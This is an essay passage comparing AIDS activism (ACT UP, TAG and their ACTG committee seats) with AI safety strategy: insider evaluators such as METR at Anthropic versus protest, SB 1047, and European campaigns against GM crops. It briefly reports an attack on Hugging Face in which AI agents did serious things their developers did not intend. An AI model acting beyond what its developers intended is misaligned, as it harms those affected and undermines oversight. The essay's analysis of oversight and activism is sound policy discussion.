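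AIDS activists could often find out within a few years who had been right. ACT UP members who criticized the trial of AZT in pregnancy confronted its investigators in March 1991, and researchers announced the main result in February 1994, nine months before the full paper appeared. TAG and its opponents argued in 1994 about how large a trial of a protease inhibitor had to be, and by early 1996 they had much of the answer from the ritonavir trial. But trials could not settle everything, and it is still unclear how much patients gained from TAG's reform of the NIH.

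In AI safety, small claims can be checked just as quickly. Within months, people can see whether a company has kept a promise to let evaluators in, or whether the evaluators have found a fault that its own staff missed. But nobody may ever know whether insiders or protesters did more to prevent a catastrophe. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. If it does not, insiders can credit safety research, protesters can credit public pressure, and sceptics can say there was never any danger.

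The world's survival would be weak evidence that a safety policy had worked. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. It would be very valuable, but the world would probably survive with or without it. Someone who was 50% confident that the policy worked should be only about 51% confident after seeing the world survive. By contrast, the deaths in the first AZT trial settled the main question within months.

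Accidents short of catastrophe can provide some evidence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay from 2026, says that the danger still feels abstract because nothing has "really happened… yet". The attack on Hugging Face in July had a real victim and showed that AI agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, but it did not show whether evaluators or protesters are more likely to prevent the next attack.

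### A committee seat and an evaluator's post

The closest parallel between the two movements is between an activist's seat on an ACTG committee and METR's post at Anthropic. Each let critics watch an institution from the inside, but on different terms:

| | Activist on an ACTG committee | METR's evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The Community Constituency Group supplied representatives, though it is unclear who chose its first members | Anthropic made the agreement with METR, which supplies six of its employees |
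| Who pays them? | Unclear | METR employs them, and Anthropic provides computers and office space |
| What can they see? | Trial plans and committee debates, but not always a drug company's data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models |
| Do they have a vote? | Yes, one among many | Anthropic has not announced one |
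| What can they publish? | Harrington criticised the ACTG openly, but the exact rules are unclear | Their findings, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| What happens if they resign? | Activists could send someone else or discourage patients from joining trials | METR could explain why in public, and Anthropic could carry on or find another evaluator |

These terms matter most when the insider thinks the institution is making a mistake. In 1992 Harrington suspected that the dose in the ACTG's saquinavir trial was too low. Two of the researchers looked at some papers in private and told him the dose was fine. Harrington had a vote, but he could not stop the trial unless he persuaded most of the committee, and he had to argue without seeing the papers.

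METR would probably have seen the equivalent papers at Anthropic. It did not need a vote when it disagreed with the company about whether the July models might have crossed a warning threshold, because it could publish its view.

Unlike METR, Harrington and TAG could take their doubts to a regulator, and in 1994 the FDA could refuse to approve saquinavir. The ACTG only tested the drug, and Roche still needed the FDA's permission to sell it. The United States has no agency that must approve an AI model before a company releases it. If Anthropic disagrees with METR, METR can appeal to the public, journalists or Congress, but none of them can quickly stop a release.

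An activist's resignation could also have hurt the ACTG more than METR's departure would hurt Anthropic. An activist who left an ACTG committee in protest could have told patients that a trial was not worth joining, and a trial already short of participants might have failed. If METR left Anthropic, the company would be embarrassed but could go on training its models the next day. So METR has fewer ways to make the institution change its plans than Harrington had, even though it can see more than he could.

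### What each side could take from the AIDS case

People who favour insider work can point out that TAG got Roche to enlarge a saquinavir trial without threatening a protest. TAG's members had learned the statistics from researchers while keeping their own aims. AI is at least as technical as drug testing, and outsiders cannot find out on their own how fast a company's research is speeding up.

Some insiders go further and argue against having a protest wing at all. Leicht writes in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement is "quite likely to do more harm than good". The AIDS case does little to support this view. ACT UP's demonstrations did not stop its negotiators from winning votes on the ACTG's committees in 1990, and most of TAG's founders had been demonstrators.

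The campaign to widen the definition of AIDS makes the strongest case for protest, because the officials who resisted it were not obvious enemies. According to LPE Project's *How Feminists Transformed the Law and Science of AIDS*, CDC officials saw themselves as progressive, friendly to gay people and committed to evidence. They were concerned about the lack of data, but they also worried that a wider definition would overwhelm the health care system and weaken the agency's scientific authority. It took a lawsuit and years of protest to change the definition. Many people who run AI companies also sincerely worry about safety, and the CDC's example suggests that good intentions may not be enough when a change is expensive or embarrassing.

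Protesters can also cite SB 1047, a California bill that AI safety advocates proposed in 2024. It applied only to very large or expensive models, and would have required developers to publish their safety procedures, submit to annual outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* concludes that moderation gained nothing, and that a mass movement must first make a pause politically possible. But one veto does not show that a stricter bill would have done better, and the EU adopted several of the insiders' proposals in the same year.

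Accounts written for activists often credit ACT UP's success to both negotiation and protest. The Forge, a publication for organisers, describes an "effective inside/outside strategy". Socialist Alternative, an American socialist organisation, uses the same phrase and says that the division of 1992 "arrested the momentum of the movement". That blames the split too much, since infighting and deaths had already weakened ACT UP. But the activists won their first seats while negotiators and protesters still belonged to one group, so protesters can fairly argue that insiders should not try to do without them.

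There is also a good argument that the AIDS case can't guide either wing. AIDS activists dealt mainly with two public agencies in one country, and Congress could change the law that governed those agencies, as it did in 1993. AI companies are private. They compete with each other, and so do the countries they work in. An effective pause might need the agreement of several companies and at least two governments. Epstein writes that medicine is more open to outsiders than areas of science and technology that are less public, less applied or less political. AI is applied and has become political, but much of the most important work happens inside private companies.

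These differences affect the conditions that made both strategies work for AIDS activists. Insiders could rely on researchers' need for patients and on a regulator that could refuse a drug. Protesters could target officials who could grant their demands and mostly shared their aim of finding treatments. The AIDS case is therefore a poor guide to whether someone worried about AI should join a company or a protest. It is more useful on narrower questions, such as whom insiders answer to and what they may publish, because these come up whenever an institution lets its critics in.

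### Protests against genetically modified crops

In 2023, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests looked for lessons in the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, reading for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. GM crops were a lucrative new technology from powerful companies, and the campaigners wanted to stop them, so their aims were much closer than ACT UP's to those of AI protesters.

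The protesters against GM crops succeeded quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In 1999 the EU in effect stopped approving new GM crops for several years. The researcher found no protests of tens of thousands of people. This suggests that a small movement can be enough if other conditions are right. The protesters had allies in several governments, and individual countries could ban a crop that the EU had approved. The public had also just been alarmed by mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, although neither involved GM food.

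The researcher thought the biggest obstacle for AI protesters was the lack of politicians who supported a pause. The researcher advised protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about the injustice of a few executives taking risks on everyone's behalf, to seek allies among artists, and to consider disrupting prominent AI events but not to sabotage computer chip production. Some conditions have since improved. Senator Bernie Sanders has publicly warned about existential risk, and the attack on Hugging Face was the kind of alarming event that helped the campaign against GM crops. But the San Francisco protests did not grow steadily afterwards.

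The protests against GM crops are a worse precedent for AI safety than AIDS activism in one important respect, because the protesters had no allies inside Monsanto, the leading GM company. AI protesters have allies inside AI companies, and the researcher worried that disruptive protests might drive them away. ACT UP's experience is somewhat reassuring, since its experts kept working with officials while other members disrupted those officials' speeches.

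A reader of the research raised a different problem: most plant biology experts think Europe was wrong to restrict GM crops so severely. The researcher agreed that Europe had over-regulated them but thought the concerns about AI were more credible.
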